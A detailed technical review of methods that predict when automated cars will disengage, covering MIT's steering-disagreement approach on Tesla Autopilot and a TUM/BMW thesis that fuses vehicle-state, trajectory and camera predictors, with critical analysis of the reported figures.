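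The two systems are likely to share some errors because the second, which the 2019 paper describes as independently trained, learned from Autopilot's own steering angles. If Autopilot regularly follows an old lane marking through roadworks and drivers let it, those frames enter the training data as examples of correct steering. As the network gets better at imitating Autopilot, its disagreements can reveal less about Autopilot's habits. A network trained on human steering would avoid this problem, but it would also disagree with Autopilot over harmless differences in style.

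Fridman and colleagues measured shared errors in a different task, image classification. They gave 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, to two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which disagreed on 23.3 percent of them. Assuming that a human would correctly classify every photograph the networks disagreed on, the team calculated that ResNet-50's error rate would fall from 25.2 to 10.7 percent. Sending the human the same number of randomly chosen photographs would lower it only to 19.3 percent.

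Disagreement is clearly informative in that experiment, and the authors were struck by how differently the two networks failed. But on the remaining 10.7 percent of photographs, which account for 42 percent of ResNet-50's errors, both networks chose the same wrong label. If their errors had been independent, both networks would have been wrong on only 7.3 percent of the photographs, and they would seldom have picked the same wrong label out of 1,000.

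Using more accurate networks may not stop them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. It is not known whether this also holds for steering networks. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) looked at vision networks for cars and concluded that the correlation between errors must be extremely low for redundancy to make it easier to prove a car safe by testing. A warning system can tolerate more correlation than a safety proof, since it would still be useful if it caught only half of Autopilot's errors.

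### The demonstration in a car

The team also ran the method live in a Tesla Model S with the first version of Autopilot. A webcam on the dashboard fed a small computer, which ran the steering network and read the car's steering angle. A 23-inch screen in the middle of the car showed the network's angle and the car's, with the words "disagreement detected" when the gap between them was large. The delay from camera to screen was less than 200 milliseconds.

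Fridman and colleagues write that the system "appears to work reliably" in evening rush-hour traffic and that it warned the driver of difficult situations several times. They don't count the alarms or say how many were false. In the video, MIT presents the drive as proof that the method runs in real time and leaves the evidence of its accuracy to the paper. The warning text became a stronger red as the disagreement grew, but the team later considered this a poor way to display the disagreement.

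At one point in the video, the driver takes the wheel, and the comparison continues with the driver's steering in place of Autopilot's. The narrator suggests that a large gap might then mean the driver is distracted. It could also mean the driver is changing lanes, which a network trained to keep the lane would not predict.

### One threshold instead of a trained classifier

The MIT method fits only one number to the disengagement logs, the threshold δ. The steering network is trained without any record of which moments ended in a disengagement. Fitting one number to thousands of disengagements carries little risk of overfitting, even if the team chose it on the same windows they used for the final score.

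A classifier trained on disengagements, by contrast, fits all of its parameters to the logs. It can learn that brake lights ahead often precede a takeover, even when nothing unusual has happened to the steering. It can also learn which Autopilot behaviors make drivers intervene. But it needs many disengagements from the system it is meant to monitor, and a software update may make older disengagements less relevant.

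The MIT method needs far fewer disengagements. A developer could even choose δ without any, by deciding how many alarms per hour a driver will tolerate. The method treats Autopilot as a black box, so another company could in principle sell it as an add-on. But it needs a second steering system that is good enough for its disagreements to be useful and different enough from Autopilot to disagree at the right moments. Kuhn objects that nothing guarantees such differences, and when he rebuilt the method on data from BMW's test fleet, its AUC was only 0.578.

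## BMW's test fleet: prediction from vehicle state and planned trajectories

Kuhn trained a classifier directly on disengagements. Developers rarely share recordings of disengagements, but his doctoral project at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) was a joint project with BMW, which gave him the logs of its development vehicles. He built three failure predictors, one each from the car's motion, its planned trajectories and its camera images, and then averaged their outputs.

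The car's motion and the driving policy's plans both consist of a few numbers per time step, and similar networks can process them. Comparing the two should therefore show whether trouble appears first in the motion or in the plans.

### Six months of test drives

The recordings cover six months of driving on city streets and highways around Munich, at all times of day and in snow, rain, fog and sun. BMW's prototypes drove themselves with a safety driver at the wheel. Kuhn places the system at Level 3 of the industry's six-level scale, meaning the car does all the driving and the person need not watch the road but has to take over on request. Tesla's Autopilot, by comparison, is Level 2.

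The system-triggered disengagements occurred when the car violated a safety requirement. In such systems, this can be a minimum distance to other vehicles, a minimum confidence in the detected objects or a minimum quality of the sensor data. Kuhn pooled these disengagements with the human-triggered ones, for a total of 2,549, and does not report the number of each. He also does not mention removing routine switch-offs, such as those at the end of a test route.

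Pooling disengagements by the car with those by the safety driver makes the results harder to interpret. If the car switches off whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead gets too small, a predictor can do well by detecting that the gap is closing, and the developer already has a rule for that. Anticipating a safety driver's decision is presumably harder, and more valuable, because the car would have kept driving. The predictor could be much more accurate for one kind than the other, and a single accuracy figure would not show this. Kuhn lists separating the two as future work.

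A major advantage of human-triggered disengagements is that they provide labels without extra work. Test drives need a safety driver anyway, and every intervention marks a scene that the policy could not handle, at least in that driver's opinion. The TUM press release *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* adds that central storage lets every vehicle benefit from the whole fleet's data.

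The thesis doesn't say how far or for how many hours the fleet drove in those six months, so the fleet's real rate of disengagement is unknown. The "over 14 hours of driving data" it mentions consist only of the ten-second clips that Kuhn cut out for training and testing (2 × 2,549 × 10 seconds is 14.2 hours). MfgRobots' *TUM AI System Predicts Self‑Driving Car Failures Up to 7 Seconds Early* describes them as 14 hours of autonomous driving with around 2,500 interventions, which would mean that someone had to step in every 20 seconds.

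### Ten seconds with one label

Kuhn kept the ten seconds before each disengagement. He went no further back because a car at 50 km/h covers almost 140 metres in that time, so earlier data may come from a point far from the cause of the failure. He drew the same number of ten-second sequences at random from undisturbed automated driving, so failures make up half of his data, a far higher share than in real driving.

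The logs contain ten measurements per second, or 100 per sequence. A three-second window contains 30 measurements. Sliding the window forward one measurement at a time gives 100 − 30 + 1 = 71 windows per sequence, and about 362,000 in total.

Every window takes the label of its whole sequence, so the first window of a failure sequence is labelled "failure" even though it ends seven seconds before the disengagement. If a van pulls out of a side street two seconds before the safety driver takes over, 51 of the 71 windows end before the van appears and are labelled "failure" although they show ordinary driving.

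No model could predict the van from those 51 windows. A model can still reduce its training error on them by learning which kinds of ordinary driving tend to come before trouble, such as slow city traffic. Training on these labels therefore encourages a model to recognise risky settings as well as developing problems.

Kuhn used 80 percent of the data for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. He counts the test set in whole sequences, 255 of each kind, so near-identical windows from one sequence should not appear in both the training and test sets. But he does not mention keeping all the sequences from one drive or place in the same set. If the cars repeatedly disengaged at the same junction, the predictor may have been tested on a junction that also appeared in its training data.

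### The state model

The first predictor uses five measurements of the car's motion: speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, lateral acceleration and angular speed (how fast the car is turning). A three-second window is therefore 150 numbers. Two 40-unit LSTM layers process the window forwards and backwards, and three small fully connected layers turn the result into a failure probability. The network has about 20,000 parameters and takes 3.8 milliseconds per prediction, so it could easily run ten times a second in a car.

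A bump in the road can disturb the measurements for a moment and produce a spurious alarm. Kuhn therefore averages the last 30 predictions:

p̄(t) = (p(t) + p(t−1) + … + p(t−29)) / 30,

where each step is a tenth of a second. The price is a delay. If the raw probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 and stays there, the average needs 1.5 seconds to reach 0.5. The tests understate this cost, because each test sequence begins with no earlier predictions to average, whereas a car on the road would always have some.

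He tried windows of five lengths. These are the results with averaging:

| Window length | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 69.5% | 0.757 |
| 2 seconds | 70.1% | 0.766 |
| 3 seconds | 78.2% | 0.846 |
| 4 seconds | 73.3% | 0.792 |
| 5 seconds | 74.2% | 0.801 |

The three-second window did much better than the four-second one, which is odd because the longer window contains everything in the shorter one and should do about as well. Kuhn trained only one network per length and compared them on the test sequences, so the difference may partly reflect a lucky training run. With 510 test sequences, chance alone could also shift an accuracy of 78 percent by three or four points either way. However, when he later retrained the state model on a slightly larger data set, which shared most of its recordings with the first, it reached an AUC of 0.852.

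Both figures are far above the rebuilt MIT method's 0.578, though the state model had the advantage of being trained on about 2,000 of the fleet's own disengagements.

With the alarm threshold lowered slightly to 0.45, the state model caught 80 percent of the failure windows. Its overall accuracy was 78.2 percent and half of the test windows were failures, so it also flagged about 24 percent of the success windows. If ordinary driving resembles the sampled sequences, the model would raise an alarm in nearly a quarter of it.

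The model recognised more than 75 percent of failures seven seconds before the disengagement. The test allowed no earlier warning, because the sequences are ten seconds long and the first window takes up three. Kuhn cites a driving-simulator study in which inattentive people took up to 40 seconds to regain full control, so even a seven-second warning may be too short for the drivers a Level 3 system is meant for.

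In an earlier version, *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) used three months of BMW drives and included the number of objects the car had detected as an additional input. They report an accuracy of more than 80 percent up to seven seconds ahead, slightly higher than in the thesis. The object count may have helped, or the smaller data set may have been easier to predict. Using the count also makes the predictor less strictly a black-box method, since the count comes from the car's perception software.

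### Slow driving and left turns

On average, the cars drove much faster in the success sequences than in the failure sequences. They began to brake about six seconds before a disengagement, slowed noticeably in the last three seconds and braked hardest when the disengagement occurred. The failure sequences also contained the sharpest left turns, and the cars' angular speed was more erratic in them.

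As with the MIT recordings, the human driver may have done some of the final braking, and Kuhn does not mention filtering it out. This could inflate the results for the last second or so, but it can hardly explain why the model does well seven seconds ahead.

To see which measurements mattered, he removed them one at a time and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 4.3 percent without angular speed, 4.1 percent without speed, 4.1 percent without steering angle, 3.7 percent without lateral acceleration and 2.7 percent without forward acceleration. He concludes that the model needs all five.

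The differences between these numbers probably mean little. The five measurements also overlap, so a network can partly reconstruct a missing one from the rest. Forward acceleration is the rate at which speed changes, and lateral acceleration is roughly speed times angular speed. For example, a car that drives at 10 metres per second and turns at 0.2 radians per second accelerates sideways at about 2 metres per second squared. Removing one input shows only what it adds to the other four, so speed could be much more important to the model than a loss of 4.1 percent suggests.

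Kuhn infers from the model's mistakes that it had learned to treat low speed as a sign of failure. Among the success sequences, the cars drove almost twice as fast in those the model classified correctly as in those it mistook for failures. Among the failure sequences, they drove over 50 percent faster in those it missed than in those it caught.

Associating slow traffic with failure is reasonable on this data, but it is a problem for a warning system. The system would raise false alarms in slow traffic that the policy handles well, and it would be most likely to miss failures at high speed, where a late takeover is most dangerous. The model also may not have learned anything specific to BMW's policy, since busy, slow streets are hard for any driver.

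In the sequences that the model misclassified, both missed failures and false alarms, the car was mostly turning left. In those it classified correctly, the average steering angle was close to zero, though left and right turns can cancel out in such an average. Kuhn suggests that the car's motion provides too little information about a left turn. In Germany, a car turning left across oncoming traffic often has to slow down and wait for a gap, whether or not the policy can handle the junction, so the five measurements may look much the same in both cases.

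The state model also has no measurement that would distinguish a warm day from an icy road. Eckehard Steinbach, who supervised the thesis, told the magazine Tech Briefs in an interview reposted by MfgRobots that repeated braking might be normal on a warm day but a sign of an impending disengagement on an icy road.

### A policy that changes its mind

The trajectory model is based on the idea that a policy in difficulty keeps revising its plan. In Kuhn's example, a car approaches an obstacle, and the policy plans four different ways around it at four successive moments. The car is still driving straight ahead, so its speed and steering look normal even though the plans already differ.

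He also shows two real sequences, chosen because they make the effect easy to see. In one, seven seconds before the disengagement, the policy plans to move into the left lane, but the car stays on the right. Each new plan needs a sharper turn to complete the lane change. Finally the policy plans to stop, and the safety driver takes over. In the other, the policy also plans a lane change to the left several times and then gives it up. In two successful sequences, the plans almost coincide, even through a bend.

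BMW's policy produced a new plan ten times a second. Each plan had 30 points, one for every tenth of a second over the next three seconds. Some of the original recordings lacked these plans, so Kuhn added another month of drives, which brought the number of disengagements to 2,624. He again drew an equal number of success sequences and used three-second windows. Each window now held 30 plans of 30 points, or 1,800 numbers.

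The points were in world coordinates, so he rotated each window to make the latest plan always point the same way. Otherwise the network might have learned that cars disengage more often when heading north. He mentions shifting the starting position to zero only when describing his plots, but he presumably did so for training too, because a network given absolute positions could memorise the places where the fleet had trouble.

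The network resembles the state model but is larger, with two LSTM layers of 100 units, four fully connected layers and about 200,000 parameters. It takes 5.9 milliseconds per prediction.

In TUM's press release, Steinbach summed up the team's approach as "we completely ignore what the car thinks". This describes the state model well enough, but a planned trajectory is very nearly what the car "thinks". The predictor that uses it is still black-box, because the plan is an output of the policy and Kuhn does not use the calculations behind it.

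### Curvature and revision

Before training the network, Kuhn checked whether plans look different ahead of a disengagement. He used two simple measures. The length of a plan is the sum of the distances between neighbouring points. For the curvature, let θ(i) be the angle between the line from point i to point i+1 and the line from point i+1 to point i+2. Thirty points give 28 such angles, and the curvature is

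C = (|θ(1)| + |θ(2)| + … + |θ(28)|) / 28.

The curvature was steady at around 25 degrees in success sequences and above 45 degrees in the four seconds before a disengagement. These values are most likely sums of the 28 angles rather than averages, because an average of 25 degrees would mean that the planned path turned through 700 degrees, or nearly two full circles, in three seconds. The thesis also describes the measure as a sum in one place.

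Plans were also a little shorter before a disengagement, averaging 30.9 metres compared with 34.2. Every plan covers the same time, so its length measures planned speed, and these averages correspond to about 38 and 42 km/h. According to Kuhn, curvature was already rising and length falling ten seconds before the disengagement.

But neither measure compares one plan with the next. Here are two invented cars whose plans have only five points each, which make four line segments and three angles. Directions are in degrees to the left of straight ahead, and curvature is the plain sum of the angles.

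| | Segments of the first plan | Segments of the next plan | Curvature of each plan | Average change in the shared segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, steady bend | 0°, 10°, 20°, 30° | 10°, 20°, 30°, 40° | 30° | 0° |
| Car B, obstacle ahead | 0°, 5°, 10°, 10° | 0°, −5°, −10°, −10° | 10° | 13° |

The last three segments of the first plan cover the same moments as the first three of the next. Car A follows its plan exactly, so the overlapping segments agree. Car B's policy has switched from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right, so its overlapping segments differ by 5, 15 and 20 degrees. But car A has three times the curvature of car B, so this measure makes car A look more worrying even though it is only on an ordinary bend.

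The rise from 25 to 45 degrees shows that the policy plans sharper manoeuvres before a disengagement, but this could be because more disengagements happen at junctions. The rise is only indirect evidence that the policy keeps revising its plans. Measuring the change in the shared segments, as in the last column, would test this directly, but Kuhn does not report that measurement.

### Which input gives the earlier warning

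To find out whether the full trajectories were worth using, Kuhn compared four predictors:

| Predictor | Input | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | curvature and length of one plan | 0.719 |
| LSTM | curvature and length over three seconds | 0.779 |
| State LSTM | the car's motion over three seconds | 0.852 |
| Trajectory LSTM | all points of all plans over three seconds | 0.872 |

A support vector machine is a simpler classifier, and here it has no access to earlier plans. Adding three seconds of history raised the AUC by 0.06, and replacing the two hand-made features with the full plans raised it by another 0.093. Plan revision could have contributed to the second gain, because only the plans' full set of points shows whether successive plans agree.

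The planned trajectories also reveal the car's speed and how sharply it turned, because all 30 plans in a window share one coordinate system and each starts where the car was at the time. Together, the starting points trace the path the car drove. The trajectory model therefore receives most of what the state model receives, plus the plans. On this view, the plans added only 0.02 to the AUC. Kuhn could have isolated their contribution by keeping the starting points and deleting the rest of each plan, but he reports no such experiment.

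The 0.02 difference in AUC is uncertain. With about 262 test sequences of each kind, an AUC near 0.86 has a standard error of roughly 0.016 if each sequence counts as one observation. The difference in accuracy was smaller, at 79.6 versus 78.8 percent. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, the conference paper on this model, reports a gain of more than 3 percent over earlier work with similarly simple data. The thesis reports a somewhat smaller gain from tests of both models on the same data.

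The trajectory model recognised more of the failures when the disengagement was at least three seconds away, while the state model did slightly better in the last three seconds. According to Kuhn, a change of plan takes a few seconds to show up in the car's motion, which is then more informative because it shows what the car is really doing. This agrees with *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), which found state data useful for fast changes just before a failure, such as sudden braking or swerving. But the state model could also have done better late because it was picking up the safety driver's first touch of the brake or the wheel.

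The trajectory model does not seem to depend on low speed in the same way. Average speed and steering angle were nearly the same in the sequences it predicted correctly and those it got wrong. The averages fluctuated more for the wrong predictions, but only about a fifth of its predictions were wrong, and averages over fewer sequences fluctuate more.

Kuhn suggests adding information from inside the driving policy, such as lists of detected objects or the predicted movements of other road users. Advani and colleagues, who cite the BMW work, tested a similar idea on the planner VAD. Using 512 numbers from inside the planner, they predicted large gaps between its path and the human's with an AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.924 using information from outside it. Adding the internal numbers to the outside information brought no clear improvement. This result supports BMW's choice to work from outside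 the policy, although the labels were not disengagements and the predictions used one plan at a time.

### Plan revision in other planners

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) presents a monitor that directly measures disagreement between successive plans, for robot policies that can generate many possible action sequences for the same situation. At each step, the monitor compares the new batch of sequences with the previous one over the period that both cover. The hypothesis is the same as Kuhn's, that a large change goes with later failure. The monitor also uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress on its task, because a policy can fail while its plans stay consistent, as when a car steadily plans to drive into a closed lane.

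In some planners, the revisions themselves cause the crash. *SanD-Planner* (2026) describes a robot approaching a pillar that it can pass equally well on either side. A version of the planner that chose the best path from scratch at every step kept switching between left and right until the robot hit something. Giving the planner information about its previous plan made such collisions less common.

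Frequent replanning can also be harmless. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that Apollo, Baidu's driving software, routinely adjusts its trajectory while turning, and that another planner, FrenetiX, replans when its route calls for a lane change. The testing tool in that paper therefore counts a change of plan as a reaction only if a likely cause is nearby, such as another vehicle or a traffic light. Kuhn likewise accepts that plans can change a lot in undisturbed driving, and he left the network to learn which changes matter.

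The predictor may not transfer to newer policies, because developers now treat inconsistent plans as a fault to remove. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) presents an end-to-end planner that matches its candidate trajectories against past ones to avoid abrupt changes, along with a measure of planning consistency. Such a planner might produce a smooth series of plans even when it is just as uncertain about the obstacle ahead, and a predictor trained on the older policy's inconsistent plans would then have much less signal to use.

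## BMW's test fleet: prediction from camera images and combined inputs

Kuhn also built a predictor that uses images from the front camera, because the car's motion and planned trajectories don't show the street. A predictor that uses only those inputs can't distinguish a crowded junction from an empty one if the car drives and plans the same way in both. The camera predictor was more accurate than the other two, and averaging the outputs of all three improved the result further.

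### Four frames in one image

The image model uses the same 2,549 disengagements as the state model and the same undisturbed sequences. Three seconds of video contain 30 frames at ten per second, which is a lot to process for every prediction. Kuhn kept four of them, one second apart, converted them to greyscale and subtracted each from the next. If F(t) is the frame at t seconds, the network receives

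F(t) − F(t−1), F(t−1) − F(t−2), F(t−2) − F(t−3)

as the three channels of a single image. He adapted the idea from Fridman and colleagues, whose frames were a third of a second apart.

The three channels record when something changed, as these invented brightness values show for a white car that cuts across grey asphalt.

| Pixel | t−3 | t−2 | t−1 | t | Three channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt that the car covers now | 90 | 90 | 90 | 200 | 110, 0, 0 |
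| Asphalt that it covered a second ago | 90 | 90 | 200 | 90 | −110, 110, 0 |
| Cloudy sky | 220 | 220 | 220 | 220 | 0, 0, 0 |

In a real case from the thesis, a car cuts in from the right at an intersection. The earliest difference image shows the traffic lights above the road, the next one shows the other car as a light grey patch, and in the last one the car blocks the way.

Kuhn argues that subtracting one frame from another highlights moving objects such as pedestrians and cars, and sets the unchanging road and horizon close to zero. This works best when the test car is standing still. At 40 km/h the camera moves 11 metres between frames, so parked cars and lamp posts also change position in the image.

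Finally, he cropped each image to a square and shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for the networks he wanted to use. The crop presumably removes the left and right edges of the frame, where crossing traffic first appears.

### Reusing networks trained on photographs

About 2,000 disengagements are very few for training an image network with millions of parameters. Each disengagement supplies 70 difference images, but neighbouring images are nearly identical. Kuhn therefore started from four existing networks already trained to sort more than a million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Their early layers respond to edges, corners and simple shapes, which are also common in traffic images.

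He replaced the final layer, which chooses among the 1,000 categories, with one that chooses between failure and success. He trained only the later layers on the difference images. He also rotated, shifted and cropped the training images slightly at random to make them harder to memorise. The network predicts the probability of failure ten times a second, and the last 30 predictions are averaged, as in the state model.

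| Network | Layers (retrained) | Parameters | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 53 (20) | 3.5 million | 81.0% | 0.887 |
| AlexNet | 8 (5) | 61.0 million | 83.5% | 0.905 |
| ResNet18 | 18 (10) | 11.7 million | 82.3% | 0.906 |
| ResNet50 | 50 (10) | 25.6 million | 83.6% | 0.917 |

All four did better than the state model, which had an AUC of 0.846 on the same test sequences. Kuhn chose ResNet50 for the rest of his experiments, but its lead over AlexNet and ResNet18 is small compared with the standard error, which is about 0.013 for an AUC near 0.91 with 255 test sequences of each kind. AlexNet, a network from 2012, came within 0.1 percentage points of ResNet50's accuracy, so the choice of network seems to have mattered much less than the choice of input.

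Seven seconds before the disengagement, ResNet50 recognised over 82 percent of failures, compared with just over 75 percent for the state model. The image model's advantage was greatest when the disengagement was more than three seconds away. This makes sense because a car at 38 km/h covers about 74 metres in seven seconds. A junction at that distance is usually visible on camera, but the car's speed and steering may not have changed yet.

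But the camera may also have given the network a rough measure of speed. Among the cases ResNet50 classified correctly, the car drove much more slowly in failures than in successes. Kuhn suggests that the network had learned how much successive frames typically differ in each class, and that it misclassified cases when an unusual speed made the differences larger or smaller. The thesis reports no test on failures and successes matched for speed, which would show how much information the network gets from the street itself.

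Images also make it easier for a network to memorise places, which matters because the training and test sets may share locations. A network that has learned the buildings around a troublesome junction could recognise that junction in the test data. It could hardly do this from the five motion measurements.

### What the activation maps highlight

To find out which parts of an image influenced the networks, Kuhn used class activation maps. The last convolutional layer of a network produces many small grids, each of which has high values wherever a particular learned feature appears. If f₁, f₂ and so on are these grids and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights that connect them to the class "failure", the map at position (x, y) is

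M(x, y) = w₁ f₁(x, y) + w₂ f₂(x, y) + …

A high value means the features at that position pushed the network towards "failure". If the network classified the scene as a success, the map uses the weights for "success" instead. AlexNet has several layers after its last grids, so Kuhn used a variant that derives the weights from gradients.

He shows maps for four test images, two from successful drives and two from failure sequences. All four networks had classified all four images correctly. In the successful scenes, the highlighted areas include an empty road and a car far ahead. In one failure scene, they include a traffic light, the cars in front and a construction crane, and in the other, a car cutting in from the right. ResNet50's maps are the most compact, each with one distinct region, while AlexNet's are scattered over seemingly irrelevant areas.

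These are sensible things to look for, and a network that relied on dirt on the lens would probably have produced different maps. However, four correctly classified examples are little evidence of how the network treats the other test images, and no evidence of why it fails. Tidy maps don't indicate accuracy either, since AlexNet was almost as accurate as ResNet50.

The maps also differ between networks. In the scene with the crane, ResNet18's map emphasizes the crane more, while ResNet50's highlights only the traffic light and the car ahead. Both networks predicted a failure, so at least one of them could do so without relying much on the crane. MobileNetV2's map highlights a traffic light in a successful scene as well, so a highlighted traffic light doesn't by itself indicate danger.

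A map shows where the influential features are, but it doesn't identify them. ResNet50's final grids have only 7 by 7 cells for images of this size, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The network also works from difference images, while the thesis lays the maps over ordinary photographs, so apparent attention to a crane could be a response to strong edges that moved between frames. A more direct test would be to paint the crane out of all four frames and check whether the failure probability falls. That would still only show what affects the prediction, and the safety driver may have taken over for a reason unrelated to the construction site.

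### Two older methods on the same data

Kuhn rebuilt two earlier methods and ran them on BMW's recordings. One was the MIT method, which uses a difference in steering between two systems as the warning. He trained a steering network on the successful sequences and compared its steering angle with the car's.

The other method comes from *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018). They let a steering network drive in a simulator and estimated its uncertainty with dropout, running the network 128 times per image. Kuhn replaced dropout with an ensemble, which is faster and had given better uncertainty estimates elsewhere. He trained the same steering network five times from different random starting values and used the variance of the five predicted steering angles as the failure score.

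| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two steering systems | 56.6% | 0.578 |
| Variance within an ensemble of five | 63.1% | 0.635 |
| State model | 78.2% | 0.846 |
| ResNet50 on difference images | 83.6% | 0.917 |

Seven seconds before a disengagement, the ensemble performed no better than chance. According to the thesis, the image models outperform the earlier methods by up to 32 percent in relative terms. ResNet50's accuracy was 20.5 percentage points higher than the ensemble's.

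The comparison favours the new models because they were trained on about 2,000 disengagements of the same fleet, on the same kinds of roads as the test set. The older methods use no disengagements for training. Kuhn acknowledges this and notes that it also makes them easier to apply to a new system. A fairer comparison would have used some of the labels with the older scores too, for instance by training a small classifier on the steering gap and the ensemble variance together. Kuhn could also have rebuilt the method of Hecker and colleagues, which also trains a classifier on recorded errors. A classifier that used speed alone would have been a useful baseline, since the cars were slower before disengagements.

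The new setting may also help explain why the MIT method's accuracy fell from 90.4 to 56.6 percent. The Teslas were keeping their lane, whereas BMW's cars also turned at city junctions. Like the network of Hecker and colleagues, the rebuilt steering network was not given the route, so the two steering angles would often differ at junctions even when nothing was wrong. Many of BMW's disengagements may also have had little to do with steering. The MIT test included the second after each disengagement, whereas Kuhn's windows ended at the disengagement.

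Poor training is a less likely explanation for the drop in accuracy. The steering network was trained on less than six hours of driving, but its average error was 1.2, close to the 1.1 that the thesis gives for the original. Too many things changed at once to trace the drop to any one of them.

The uncertainty method had a different problem in the BMW test because the five steering networks did not control the car. Their uncertainty could be informative only in scenes that were also difficult for BMW's driving policy. In the simulator, Michelmore and colleagues had measured the uncertainty of the network that was driving.

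Kuhn also rebuilt the weaker of two versions of the method that Michelmore and colleagues had tried. The weaker version uses a network that outputs a steering angle, and the other uses a network that chooses among 200 narrow ranges of angles. Michelmore's group labelled 200 images by hand according to whether the chosen angle would take the car off the road. Using the variance of the steering-angle network's repeated outputs to detect unsafe angles gave an AUC of only 0.64, almost the same as the ensemble's 0.635 on BMW's data, although the tasks differ.

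For the second network they could use mutual information, which had an AUC of 0.77. Mutual information is high when repeated runs of the network each give one direction a high probability but differ on which direction. If half the runs give "left" a probability of 1 and the other half give "right" a probability of 1, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. If every run gives both directions a probability of one half, it is zero, because the runs all give the same result.

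In the simulator, mutual information predicted crashes three seconds ahead with a true-positive rate of 73 percent and a false-positive rate of 28 percent. The thesis cites the 73 percent but attributes it to the variance. A rebuilt version that used mutual information might have done better on BMW's data, but it would still have measured the uncertainty of a network that wasn't driving the car.

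### Averaging three probabilities

The three predictors made different kinds of mistakes. The state model tended to misjudge left turns, whereas ResNet50 tended to classify scenes with a lot of steering as successes. The trajectory model's errors had no clear connection with average speed or steering angle. Kuhn therefore combined the predictors by late fusion, using the unweighted average of their separate failure probabilities as the final score.

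Suppose the image model outputs 0.95, the trajectory model 0.45 and the state model 0.40. The fused probability is

(0.95 + 0.45 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.60,

which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system predicts a failure. The thesis says that a failure is predicted only if more than one model consistently gives a high probability, but in this example one very confident model is enough. The system then averages the fused values over the last 30 predictions.

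The alternative is early fusion, in which a single network receives all the inputs and can learn how they interact. It might learn, for example, that a car waiting in a side street matters more when the planned trajectory passes close in front of it. An average of three separate outputs cannot represent such a rule. Kuhn decided against early fusion partly because a network can score almost perfectly on the training data from the images alone, so a joint network might not have learned to use the other inputs. Late fusion also lets a developer add an input without retraining the existing models, and it shows which input led to a warning. He tried learning the weights of the average, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

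For the fusion tests, he retrained all three models on the larger set of 2,624 disengagements, so ResNet50's AUC is 0.915 here instead of the 0.917 given above.

| Input | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| State | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Trajectories | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Images | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| State and trajectories | 81.1% | 0.883 |
| Images and state | 88.2% | 0.953 |
| Images and trajectories | 88.8% | 0.956 |
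| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 |

Adding either of the other inputs to the images raised the AUC by about 0.04, which is too large a gain to attribute to chance. Adding the state data to the images and trajectories left the AUC unchanged and raised the accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, or fewer than two of the roughly 524 test sequences. State data and trajectories were almost interchangeable as additions to the images, most likely because both contain the car's recent motion. The gain is therefore little evidence of how useful the policy's plans are.

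Some of the gain may come from averaging itself. Two imperfect models with different random errors usually do better together than either does alone, even when they use the same input. Kuhn had several image networks and could have averaged two of them as a control, but the thesis does not include this comparison. If ResNet50 and AlexNet together had also reached 0.95, the extra inputs would explain little of the gain.

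The full system takes 69.2 milliseconds per prediction, which is fast enough for ten predictions a second. The image network accounts for 59.5 of those milliseconds.

### Seven seconds ahead

The fused system recognised over 86 percent of failures seven seconds before the disengagement, with a false-positive rate below 15 percent. Its accuracy on failure sequences stayed high throughout the seven seconds, whereas the separate models were less accurate early in that period.

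A false-positive rate just under 15 percent would still be far too high for a warning in a car. Suppose a car disengages once an hour and its ordinary driving resembles the sampled success sequences. The system would sound an alarm for almost nine minutes of uneventful driving, and for eight or nine of the ten seconds before the disengagement. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more failures. A system with the same error rates could still be quite useful for choosing which recordings an engineer should watch first.

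Kuhn does not expect any predictor to catch every failure, because some depend on events such as a pedestrian suddenly stepping into the road. Several seconds earlier, a camera can show only that this might happen there. Likewise, if a predictor gave a correct warning seven seconds before the car cut in at the intersection, it must have responded to the intersection or the traffic, because the car had not yet begun to cut in. A high score at seven seconds therefore suggests that the system is good at recognising places where safety drivers often intervene, but does not show that it foresees the events that make them intervene.

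### The journal paper and its publicity

The better-known result comes from an earlier version, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, which appeared online in December 2020 and in print in May 2022. It combined only state and camera data. Its abstract reports an accuracy of more than 85 percent seven seconds ahead, at a false-positive rate of 20 percent. Kuhn's thesis, submitted in March 2022, added planned trajectories and reports slightly higher accuracy and a slightly lower false-positive rate.

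"Accuracy" in that abstract could mean the share of failures recognised, as it does in the corresponding sentence of the thesis, or the share of all windows classified correctly. In a balanced test, the first meaning would imply that about 82.5 percent of all windows were classified correctly, and the second that the system recognised about 90 percent of failures.

The Technical University of Munich publicised the paper in a March 2021 press release, *New early warning system for self-driving cars*. The release includes the 85 percent and seven-second figures but omits the false-positive rate. The 85 percent figure is hard to judge without that rate, because a system that sounded the alarm constantly would catch every failure.

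Steinbach also says in the release that the system "knows when and where the cars have weaknesses". The claim about the image model in the journal abstract is more modest, namely that it detects "generally challenging situations such as crowded intersections". Crowded intersections are difficult for human drivers too, so recognising one requires no knowledge of BMW's software.

The researchers ran the predictor on recordings from public roads after the drives, and no safety driver received a warning. Kuhn's thesis lists running it in a vehicle as future work, with the car switching to a more cautious driving mode whenever the failure probability crosses a threshold. Some outlets made the system sound closer to use than it was. NVIDIA, whose processors the team used, wrote that the model had made its predictions "when tested on public roads".

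## A sidewalk robot that learns which actions lead to disengagement

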